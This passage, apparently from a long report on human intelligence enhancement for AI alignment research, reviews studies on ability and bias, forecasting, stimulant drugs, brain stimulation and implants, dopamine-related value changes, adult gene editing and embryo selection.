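Counts of papers and medals show how often able people succeed, but not how many false ideas they believe. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described his own mistakes. In 1998, the mathematician Carlos Simpson argued that the main result of a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the result until 2013. By then he had begun to promote using computers to check proofs, because he no longer trusted himself and his colleagues to find every error.

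A single case can't show whether very able people make such mistakes more or less often than others. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, later joined by Maggie Toplak, studied a related fault they call myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions or group. In one experiment, they told American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. When the car was an American Ford and the question was whether Germany should ban it, about 51 per cent supported a ban. Students with higher SAT scores showed as much bias as those with lower scores.

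In 2007 Stanovich and West reported two larger experiments with 1,484 students, who judged claims that were uncomfortable for some of them, such as one about the dangers of passive smoking. Smokers doubted that claim more than non-smokers did. Across eight comparisons of this kind, they found very little sign that more able students were less biased. In 2012, with Russell Meserve, they also found that more able people were just as likely as anyone else to think they were less biased than others, and sometimes slightly more likely.

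Most reasoning errors do become rarer as ability rises. Total scores on Stanovich, West and Toplak's long test of rational thinking, which included probability and scientific reasoning, correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. Myside bias is an exception, which is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because it is close to the fault they most hope enhancement will cure. However, the students were judging political and social claims and had no strong reason to get them right. An alignment researcher would have more reason to be careful, but would also be more attached to the theory in question.

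Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that ability could make bias worse. In their study of 1,111 Americans, some participants saw a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75 per cent of users improved, compared with 84 per cent of non-users, but it looks effective because more users improved in total. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect on crime of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The most numerate were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among the least numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan argued that numerate people do the harder calculation only when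 the obvious answer displeases them.

Two later studies found political bias but no reliable sign that it grew with numeracy. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a preregistered plan, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the idea in 2023 on a large, representative sample of Americans. The bias did not shrink with numeracy either, which agrees with Stanovich and West. These experiments suggest that greater ability leaves this kind of bias roughly unchanged.

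Forecasting measures more directly whether people know how much to trust their own judgement. In a tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, volunteers gave probabilities for 199 questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed two years of forecasts from 743 of them. Accuracy had a correlation of about 0.23 with scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, and of nearly 0.5 with the number of times people revised their forecasts.

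If the relationship is causal and stays linear, a gain of 3 SD, or 45 IQ points, would improve a forecaster's accuracy by 3 × 0.23 = 0.69 SD, enough to take an average forecaster past about 75 per cent of the others. The true gain might be somewhat larger, because the volunteers were more able than the public and varied less in ability. It would still be far from the 450-fold fall in false convictions that the earlier example required. In the same research programme, less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made forecasts about 10 per cent more accurate, so some of the benefit is available without changing anyone's intelligence.

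Chris Dawson found a similar pattern in 2023 when he compared what over 36,000 British adults expected to happen to their finances with what did happen. The most able were 22 per cent more likely than the least able to have realistic expectations, 35 per cent less likely to be extremely optimistic, and 53 per cent more likely to be too pessimistic. A shift from optimism to pessimism would be an improvement in somebody deciding whether to release a superintelligence, even if it did not make them better calibrated.

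### Cooperation, honesty and concern for others

In a 2019 paper on intelligence and cooperation, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested students with Raven's matrices, put the higher and lower scorers in separate groups, and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, the players earned 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance that the pair would play another.

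The more and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally often at first, but the more intelligent groups went on to cooperate much more. Even a selfish player might do so because of the payoffs over repeated rounds. A pair plays four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, a player who keeps cooperating can expect 4 × 48 = 192 units. A player who defects from the start can expect 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the other three, for a total of 125. More intelligent players were better at seeing this and at sticking to a strategy based on it.

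This is good news for a team of enhanced researchers who depend on one another, but it is not evidence of kindness. In a single-round game, defection earns 50 and cooperation 48. Someone who secretly controlled a superintelligence would be in much the same position as a player in the last round, so the experiment can't answer Carlsmith's objection about people who are able to take over.

Studies mostly find weak links between character and intelligence. In 2022 Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined 272 studies of personality and intelligence, with over 160,000 participants. Of the five broad traits that psychologists commonly measure, openness to experience had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20, followed by neuroticism at −0.09. The correlation was even weaker for agreeableness, which covers compassion and trust. A 2013 review of 48 samples by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues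 found no consistent connection between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or a willingness to manipulate people.

Some findings are favourable. A survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, published by Armin Falk and colleagues in 2018, found that people who rated their mathematical ability higher also tended to be more altruistic. Both measures relied largely on self-reports. Thomas Frisell and colleagues linked the military test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men to court records and found more violent crime convictions among men with lower scores. But convictions count only offenders who are caught, and able people have more lawful ways to get what they want.

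A high IQ does not rule out terrible conduct. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg in 1945. They averaged about 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Their scores were high partly because running a modern state takes ability, so this sample can't be used to estimate how often intelligent people are cruel.

These studies compare the characters of different people at one time, so none of them measures value drift. People running an enhancement programme would need to know how one person's character changes when their intelligence rises. Even if intelligence and kindness were uncorrelated across a population, a treatment that raised intelligence could still make half of its users kinder and the other half colder.

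### Extending the results to enhanced researchers

How far these findings apply to an enhanced person depends on their starting IQ. Someone who went from 100 to 145 would reach a level found in thousands of SMPY participants, but someone who went from 145 to 190 would be above everyone in these samples whose score is reliable. The SMPY results don't show whether the benefits keep growing above 160 or level off there, because too few people have IQs that high.

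People born with high ability often also had educated parents, harder books and more attention as children, and they had been thinking at that level for thirty years by the time researchers counted their patents. An adult who took a treatment to raise IQ at 40 would have had none of those years, so the observed gaps may overstate what the same rise would do for that adult.

Selection can hide a benefit as well. Researchers in any demanding field differ less in ability than the public does, which makes ability look less important among them. If ability and success have a correlation of *r* in the whole population, and the spread of ability among researchers is only a fraction *u* of the population's, the correlation among researchers becomes

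*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided that the relationship is linear and the field selected its members on ability alone. With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.4, this gives 0.22. A field could thus find that its cleverest members did only slightly better than their colleagues, even though a large rise in ability would help a great deal.

The greatest difficulty is that most of the achievements SMPY and the IMO study counted had already been checked by patent examiners, referees and other mathematicians. Such checking is part of the "reality check" that Wai and Brown say scientific creativity has to pass. A scientist with twenty ideas, two of them right, can leave others to discard the rest, but whoever makes the final judgment about a superintelligence may have no such help. Studies of output are therefore much better evidence about whether enhanced people could propose better solutions than about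 whether they would know which ones to trust.

There appears to be no published study of whether IQ, olympiad results or any other measure of ability predicts success in alignment research. Researchers could easily collect the scores, and they would need only about 200 participants to detect a correlation of 0.2 with reasonable confidence. The obstacle is measuring success. Citations and job offers show which ideas colleagues like, but nobody can yet tell whether those ideas would work on a superintelligence.

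## Experiments and case reports on altering adult brains

Drugs and electrical stimulation have given healthy adults small gains in memory, attention and learning. Brain implants have restored lost abilities, but nobody has used one to make a healthy person reason better. Some treatments have changed what people want or how they judge right and wrong, although the clearest cases are in patients. Unlike studies of very able people, these experiments let researchers compare the same person with and without the treatment.

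### Stimulant drugs

People who take "smart drugs" mostly use modafinil, which treats the sleep disorder narcolepsy, or methylphenidate (Ritalin) or dextroamphetamine, which treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally. Modafinil raised test scores by an average of 0.12 SD and methylphenidate by 0.21 SD, while dextroamphetamine had no overall effect. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43 SD) and sustained attention (0.42 SD).

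The true effects may be smaller. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers because they could not get the necessary data, and researchers tend to report disappointing results less fully. *Doping in chess*, a 2026 review, suggests that the memory gains are probably a by-product of better concentration, and notes that stimulants help more when people are tired. A well-rested alignment researcher might therefore gain very little.

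Most of these studies used short, simple tests. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task closer to hard intellectual work, the knapsack problem. The solver chooses from items with given weights and values to get the most value into a knapsack that can hold only a limited weight. The obvious method is to start with the item that has the most value per kilogram, but this can fail. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth 66, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth 50 each. Taking the 6 kg item first leaves no room for another, but the two 5 kg items fit together and are worth 100.

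Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took a placebo at one session and a different drug at each of the other three, in varying order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. At each session they tried eight problems twice. People found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that, but they slightly lowered the average value of people's knapsacks. People also worked harder on the drugs. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo.

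The extra work was of poorer quality. Each time someone moved an item in or out, the knapsack gained less value on average, a drop as large as if the problems had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of this drop is expected, because people who keep rearranging a good knapsack gain little from each move. But the first full knapsack they put together was also worse, which suggests they chose less systematically from the start.

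Participants who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs. The correlation between performance on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. This weakens the case for trying to enhance researchers who are already very able. However, the participants took single, fairly high doses of drugs they were not used to, and regular users might adapt.

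*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 39 male chess players took each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. They had 15 minutes a game against a computer program matched to their strength. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved their results. The players thought for longer on the drugs and so lost more games by running out of time. Without the 183 games lost on time, they scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

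In ECNP's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), the researchers compared the improvement to always playing with the white pieces, or to rising from about 5,000th to 3,500th in the world rankings. They also said that the study was fairly small and that others should repeat it. Leaving out games lost on time could make the drugs look better than they are, because players may run short of time when they are already in a bad position. But alignment researchers seldom work under a 15-minute limit, so a drug that made them slower and more careful might suit them.

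A drug could also impair the ability Yudkowsky and Soares care about most, noticing one's own mistakes. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues, who concluded that modafinil and methylphenidate may lead people to overestimate how well they are doing. In 2013 Irena Ilieva, Joseph Boland and Martha Farah gave 46 healthy young adults mixed amphetamine salts and found little or no improvement on a range of mental tests, but the participants believed the drug had helped them. A drug that makes a wrong proposal feel more convincing without improving it would leave a researcher worse off.

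### Stimulation through the skull

Researchers can also pass weak electric currents through the scalp to make the brain cells underneath more or less active. The most widely studied method is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which uses a steady current. The best test gives two groups the same mental training while both wear electrodes, but one group receives stimulation and the other gets little or no current. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 such trials in healthy adults. Stimulation improved working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, by 0.19 SD.

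The gain was clear on the tasks people had practised, but smaller and not statistically significant on other memory tasks. Wang and colleagues could not show that the two gains differed, so some benefit may carry over to unpractised tasks. An alignment researcher would need a great deal to carry over, since nobody can practise the exact problem of aligning a superintelligence.

The next table converts these average gains into IQ points and compares them with the gains advocates want. The conversion is generous because it assumes that a gain on a test of memory or attention would be as large on a test of general reasoning.

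| Treatment | Average gain | Equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, single dose | 0.12 SD | 1.8 |
| Methylphenidate, single dose | 0.21 SD | 3.2 |
| Dextroamphetamine, single dose | None found | 0 |
| tDCS added to training | 0.19 SD | 2.9 |
| Strong enhancement | 2 to 3.3 SD | 30 to 50 |

If these gains added up fully, they would total about 8 points. The combined gain would probably be smaller, because the two drugs act on some of the same brain chemistry.

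Other kinds of current have produced similar results. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small benefits from alternating current in 56 studies with 1,797 participants, but 48 of the studies used only one session. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) tested a randomly varying current on 72 young adults who spent five days learning new kinds of arithmetic. Those who received it over the front of the brain solved calculation problems about half a second faster than those who received none. As with the stimulants, people who were already likely to do well gained least. The benefit went mainly to people with weaker connections between the front and back of the brain, who would normally have learned more slowly.

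Improving one ability may also weaken another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh in which people learned a new set of number symbols. Stimulating one area of the brain helped them learn the symbols but made it harder for them to automatically use what they had learned. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. A test of learning speed alone would have shown only the benefit of the first treatment.

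### What brain implants do

A brain–computer interface (BCI) picks up signals from brain cells and sends them to a computer. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor, play chess and browse the internet by thinking about where the cursor should go.

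Other implants have restored speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. He has used his implant at home for two years without researchers present, and works full time. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first user of its device had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

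These implants let paralysed people control a computer, but they don't improve anyone's reasoning. Arbaugh chooses his chess moves the same way he did before his accident. The implant detects the movement he intends, and software moves the cursor to match. An implant would let a paralysed mathematician write down her proofs again, but it wouldn't help her find better ones.

A faster connection would not help much either if people are limited by how fast they think, as one commenter argued on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post that proposes BCIs as a way to make AI safer. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister later estimated that people produce only about 10 bits of information per second in activities such as typing, speaking and solving puzzles. A healthy person can already convey that much by typing or speaking. The commenter thought BCIs were more promising for checking motives. For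 example, the leaders of the United States and China might use them to prove to each other that they meant to keep a treaty on AI. No existing device can do this, but one that could would also help an alignment project detect value drift.

According to Benson-Tilsen, a more basic problem with linking a brain to a computer is that nobody knows what program the computer should run to improve a person's thoughts. Connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue might be easier, since neurons can learn to use one another's signals. About half of the human brain consists of long fibres that carry signals between regions. Electronic links could add to these fibres and might be faster. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take over a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000.

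The gap is at least a hundredfold, or nearly seven doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, closing the gap would take more than 45 years, although companies may now be moving faster. Linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, so it could be possible much sooner. Benson-Tilsen thinks linking brains is worth trying but doubts that it would greatly improve philosophical problem-solving.

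More electrodes would also do more damage. According to Benson-Tilsen, current ones kill more neurons than they record from, which would be intolerable with a million electrodes. Neuralink may have found a way around this. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain and let them grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' signals, and light would send signals back. The patent does not show that the device works.

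*Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) reports that most of the electrode arrays implanted in 14 people kept detecting intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. But *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that safety studies are small and hard to compare, and that doctors have not followed patients for long enough. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty to be able to speak again, but the surgery has no proven benefit for a healthy researcher.

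Implants that improve memory are the closest thing to implants that improve thinking. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues studied 25 people who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. They trained a computer to recognise the brain activity that came before a patient forgot a word, and to stimulate the brain whenever that activity appeared. Patients recalled about 15 per cent more words when the electrodes were in one region. Epilepsy may have left these patients with more room for improvement than healthy people have, and remembering words is very different from solving a new problem.

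### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a brain chemical involved in movement and motivation. Doctors often treat the disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the largest study of the problem. They assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6 per cent had at least one of these four disorders. The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent among the rest. If the drugs caused the whole difference, about one in ten of the patients taking them had a disorder because of the treatment.

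The study alone could not prove that dopamine agonists caused the disorders, because patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. Those taking agonists were younger on average, and younger patients were more prone to the disorders, although a link remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Other evidence also points to the drugs. Weintraub and colleagues later screened 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not started treatment, and found such symptoms about as often as in healthy people. People who take dopamine agonists for restless legs syndrome can develop the same disorders without having Parkinson's disease. Most patients improve once they reduce the dose or stop taking the drug.

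Some patients who develop a compulsion keep their old values but lose some control over their behaviour, such as those who hate gambling but can't stop. Others enjoy the new habit, hide it from their families and see no reason to give it up, which is much closer to value drift. Clinicians have learned to ask relatives as well as patients about these habits, and an enhancement programme would be wise to do the same.

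Stimulants also act on dopamine, but in a different way and usually for a different purpose, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often an enhancement drug would change a healthy person's motives. We can't use the stimulant trials either, because they gave people one dose at a time and tested their memory, attention or problem-solving. To detect value drift, researchers would have to follow healthy users for months and ask them what they cared about, as well as test their cognitive performance.

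### Electrodes deep in the brain

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery in the chest. DBS reduces the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and doctors sometimes use it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A few patients have changed in striking ways. Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a man with OCD who had never cared much about music until his stimulator made him a devoted fan of Johnny Cash. He lost interest when the battery ran down and regained it after doctors replaced the battery.

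A harder case came from the Netherlands in 2004. Stimulation let a man in his sixties with severe Parkinson's disease move again, but it also made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Doctors could not find a setting that let him move without making him manic. They switched the stimulator off so that he could think clearly and asked him to choose how to live. He chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital, manic but able to move, rather than stay sane but bedridden in a nursing home.

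His doctors had to determine in which state the man was entitled to make decisions that would also apply to his other states, and they chose the one without stimulation. If Anna's treatment could be switched off, researchers who wanted to know whether her new coldness was drift could likewise ask her, while she was untreated, whether she wanted to continue. The Dutch case also shows the limit of this check, because someone may knowingly accept a change in their own mind for something they badly want. An ambitious researcher might accept some loss of sympathy in return for greater ability.

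Researchers disagree about how often DBS changes personality. In 2015 Catharine Lewis and colleagues reported that 6 of 27 Parkinson's patients thought their personality had changed after the operation, while 10 of 23 carers thought the patient's personality had changed. Carers may have noticed changes that the patients missed, or may have been reacting to a change in the relationship once the patient needed less help. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed the literature and concluded that most claims about DBS and personality rested on speculation or a few cases. Jonathan Pugh and other ethicists replied that this was a reason to do better studies, not to dismiss the concern.

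Better studies are hard to do because stimulation isn't the only thing that changes. Doctors usually reduce the patient's dopamine drugs after surgery, which can cause apathy, and the disease continues to affect the brain. The most convincing cases are therefore those like the Johnny Cash fan's, in which the change appears when the current is on and disappears when it is off. These cases show that stimulation can alter what someone wants, but they don't establish how often it does.

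### Changing moral judgements in healthy people

Some of the best evidence from healthy people comes from Molly Crockett and colleagues. In 2010 they gave volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. The volunteers then judged imaginary dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. On citalopram they were more likely to call such an act forbidden, particularly when it meant harming somebody directly.

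In a 2015 study, Crockett and colleagues gave healthy adults citalopram, levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine) or a placebo. They asked the participants how much money they would give up to prevent painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger, and the choices had real consequences.

| Drug | Paid per shock to spare themselves | Paid per shock to spare a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
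| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa | 35p | 35p |

People who took the placebo would pay more to protect the stranger than to protect themselves. Citalopram made people more willing to prevent both their own pain and the stranger's, whereas levodopa removed the extra concern for the stranger. A single pill changed how people weighed money against someone else's suffering, without anyone giving them an argument.

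These changes were temporary, and a few pence per shock is a much smaller matter than a decision about humanity's future. Millions of people take antidepressants every day without becoming morally unrecognisable to their families. But a small shift can matter when a decision is close, as it was when Anna had to choose whether to launch a superintelligence early. The shift could also be desirable. In principle, a programme could look for treatments that strengthen concern for others, though its managers would then be choosing the researchers' values for them.

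### Editing genes in adult neurons

None of these methods comes close to strong enhancement. The most ambitious proposal for adults is gene editing. Thousands of common genetic variants each appear to raise or lower intelligence very slightly, and most people carry the less favourable version of many of them. In a 2023 analysis, Denecke and Korpan argue that adults might become significantly more intelligent if their brain cells were edited. The analysis is on the reading list on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

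The tools would be derived from CRISPR, a system that bacteria use to cut up viral DNA. A guide molecule leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The original version cuts both strands there, and the cell often makes errors when it repairs the break. Newer base editors chemically change one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands, and prime editors can write in a short new sequence. A treatment to raise intelligence would need hundreds of different guides, one for each genetic variant, and would have to deliver them to billions of neurons.

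The first obstacle is getting a gene editor into brain cells. The blood–brain barrier, a tight lining of the brain's blood vessels, keeps out most large molecules. Harmless viruses can carry genes into the brain, but each holds so little DNA that an editor usually has to be split between two viruses, and both must reach the same cell. After the first dose, the immune system attacks the virus, which makes a second dose much less effective. Fatty particles can carry more and are easier to give repeatedly, but most end up in the liver. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggests using ultrasound to open the barrier briefly, which researchers are already testing for other treatments.

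Gene editing can also cause unwanted changes to DNA, and these add up. Suppose each of 500 edits has a 1 per cent chance of causing an unwanted change somewhere in a cell's DNA. The average neuron would then have five such changes, and only about one neuron in 150 would have none. Many of the changes would be harmless, but adults replace few if any of the neurons in the parts of the brain that do most of their reasoning, so any damage there would be lasting.

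Even perfect editing would do less for an adult than for an embryo. Benson-Tilsen points out that some of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, the childhood periods when the brain learns most easily have passed, and many cells would never receive the edits. If half the neurons received them and half the effect was still possible in adulthood, only about a quarter of the benefit would remain. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is about 2 or 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would be strong enhancement but is a guess. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* is more doubtful because much of the variation in people's abilities arises during early brain development.

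Recent gene-editing treatments are still far from what raising an adult's intelligence would require. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare and often fatal disease using a base editor made for him. It corrected one letter of DNA in his liver, which is far easier to reach than the brain. That year, Alexander Sousa and colleagues used prime editing in newborn mice with a severe brain disorder and corrected up to 48 per cent of the faulty DNA in samples of their cortex. The mice had fewer seizures and lived more than twice as long. Each treatment repaired a single harmful mutation, whereas an intelligence treatment would have to change hundreds of variants that each do very little, in an adult brain that already works well.

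Testing such a treatment on people would be slow and ethically difficult. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* started a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement, but left partly because academic institutions put so many obstacles in the way of research that aims to raise people above normal instead of curing a disease. Volunteers would also have to accept an irreversible change. Doctors can switch off a stimulator or stop a drug and ask the patient which state they prefer. But if gene editing made someone cleverer and colder, the only record of the earlier person's opinion would be what they had said before the treatment.

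## Genetic evidence on raising intelligence

A gene editor could reach far more of the brain in an embryo than in an adult, because an embryo has only a few cells and all the child's brain cells descend from them. Some American companies already rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and choosing the top-ranked embryo probably adds between 2 and 7 IQ points. Strong enhancement would take repeated selection or hundreds of edits, and no one is known to have produced a child using either.

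### How a polygenic score is built

Twin studies attribute roughly half of the differences in people's intelligence to their genes. But Lin and Plomin (2025) report in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* that even the most influential common genetic variants each account for less than 0.05 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Researchers therefore combine many variants into a polygenic score.

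Researchers start with DNA and test results from a very large group of people. At each of about a million places where people's DNA commonly differs, they check whether people with more copies of one variant did slightly better or worse on the test, and turn the difference into a weight. To score somebody new, they multiply the number of copies the person has of each variant (0, 1 or 2) by its weight and add up the results. Someone with two copies of a variant weighted 0.3, one copy of a variant weighted 0.2 and one copy of a variant weighted −0.1 would score 0.7 on those three variants.

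A genetic score's accuracy is usually measured by the share of the variance it explains, which is the square of its correlation with the trait. A score that correlates at 0.3 with IQ explains 9 per cent. The largest study of intelligence covered about 270,000 people and produced a score that explains about 5 per cent. A study of how long people stayed in education covered three million, and its score explains up to 9 per cent of the variance in intelligence, even though schooling is only a rough proxy for intelligence. Lin and Plomin combined the two scores and explained 12 per cent of the variance among young British adults.

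A commercial score does better, at 16.4 per cent on a short reasoning test, but outsiders can't rebuild it because the company keeps its method secret. One of the three journal reviewers recommended rejecting the work unless the company published the details.

### Prediction among siblings and across ancestries

Parents choosing an embryo are choosing among siblings, and most polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Parents who did well at school may pass on certain genetic variants and also buy more books, which makes the variants' effects look larger than they are. People also tend to marry others like themselves, and groups with different ancestry may differ in schooling for non-genetic reasons. Comparing siblings removes most of these effects, because siblings have the same parents and inherit a random selection of each parent's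 variants.

*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* compared 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins. In early adulthood, the intelligence score correlated 0.30 with ability among unrelated people, but only 0.15 between twins. For height, the correlation fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53. The commercial score's correlation also fell less, from 0.41 to 0.36 in 4,642 pairs of siblings. Its makers had left out data on education, which predicts poorly within families. After they corrected for the unreliability of the test, which has only 13 questions and gives people somewhat different results on different days, the correlation between siblings was about 0.45.

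Estimates of the most important number for embryo selection therefore range from 0.15 to 0.45. Better data and the correction explain some of the gap, but the higher figure deserves some caution until somebody outside the company can build an equally good score.

Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, most of whom had European ancestry. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves, but people usually inherit them with a nearby variant that has one, and these combinations differ between populations. Among American children, the commercial score kept 89 per cent of its strength in Hispanic children, 66 per cent in African American children and 59 per cent in a small group of East Asian children. An international enhancement programme would need much more data from the rest of the world.

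### Choosing among a few embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled how much parents would gain by picking the embryo with the highest score instead of one at random. In IQ points, the expected gain is roughly

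15 × *r* × *E* / √2,

where *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and *E* is how many SD the best of several random draws lies above the average (1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten). The √2 is needed because the variance of siblings' scores is only half that of the whole population's.

The score that Karavani and colleagues used correlated at about 0.2 with ability. Others have estimated what better scores could do. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critic of the industry deliberately assumed the best score that current methods could produce. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered a score that captured all the relevant genetic differences between siblings.

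| Score | Gain from the best of 5 embryos | Gain from the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Public intelligence score, as tested on twins (*r* = 0.15) | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, simulated | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Critic's upper estimate | – | 6 points |
| Commercial score (*r* = 0.45) | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, all genetic differences captured | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

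The critic's upper estimate and the commercial score's figure differ by only about a point. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 would only about double the gain. Even *Embryo selection*, a long analysis by a supporter, puts the maximum gain from one round of selection below 1 SD.

Companies' figures can make the gain from embryo selection look larger than it is. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (November 2026) reports that the American start-up Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the embryos with the highest and lowest estimated IQ, the gain is only about half that, or about 7 points, because parents who didn't choose would on average get an average embryo. This is in line with the commercial score.

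Any one family's result could also differ widely from the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered an example with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average. They also studied 28 large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

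### Repeated selection before birth

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could change this. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes how a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. The laboratory could repeat the process several times before anyone became pregnant.

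If each round selected one embryo in ten using a score that captured all the genetic differences, five rounds would add about 58 IQ points. The commercial score would add about 37, and the public score about 12. These figures hold only if the embryos vary as much in every round, but each round uses up some of the variation unless the laboratory brings in more families.

Other versions would skip the embryos. If scientists could make cells in a dish undergo meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm with half of the parent's chromosomes, they could pick the best half-sets, combine them and start again. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, estimates that this could raise a score by more than 10 SD within a few months for very roughly $100,000. A laboratory might instead choose individual chromosomes. If it could take the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome, and all the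 chromosomes mattered equally, the child's score would rise by about 3.8 SD, compared with 1.1 SD from choosing the best of ten embryos. Nobody can yet move whole chromosomes between cells reliably enough to do this.

Even a cell with the desired genome might not grow into a healthy baby. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of them. Benson-Tilsen's longer treatment, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, describes getting these marks right as the main bottleneck, ahead of improving the scores and making the genome. It suggests that chromosome selection might largely avoid the problem by starting from natural eggs or sperm, but notes that the method may be infeasible.

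### Editing many variants

Gene editing can introduce variants that neither parent has. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modelled this kind of editing for several diseases. They took the ten variants with the largest expected effects on each disease and calculated how common the disease would be among people with all ten edits.

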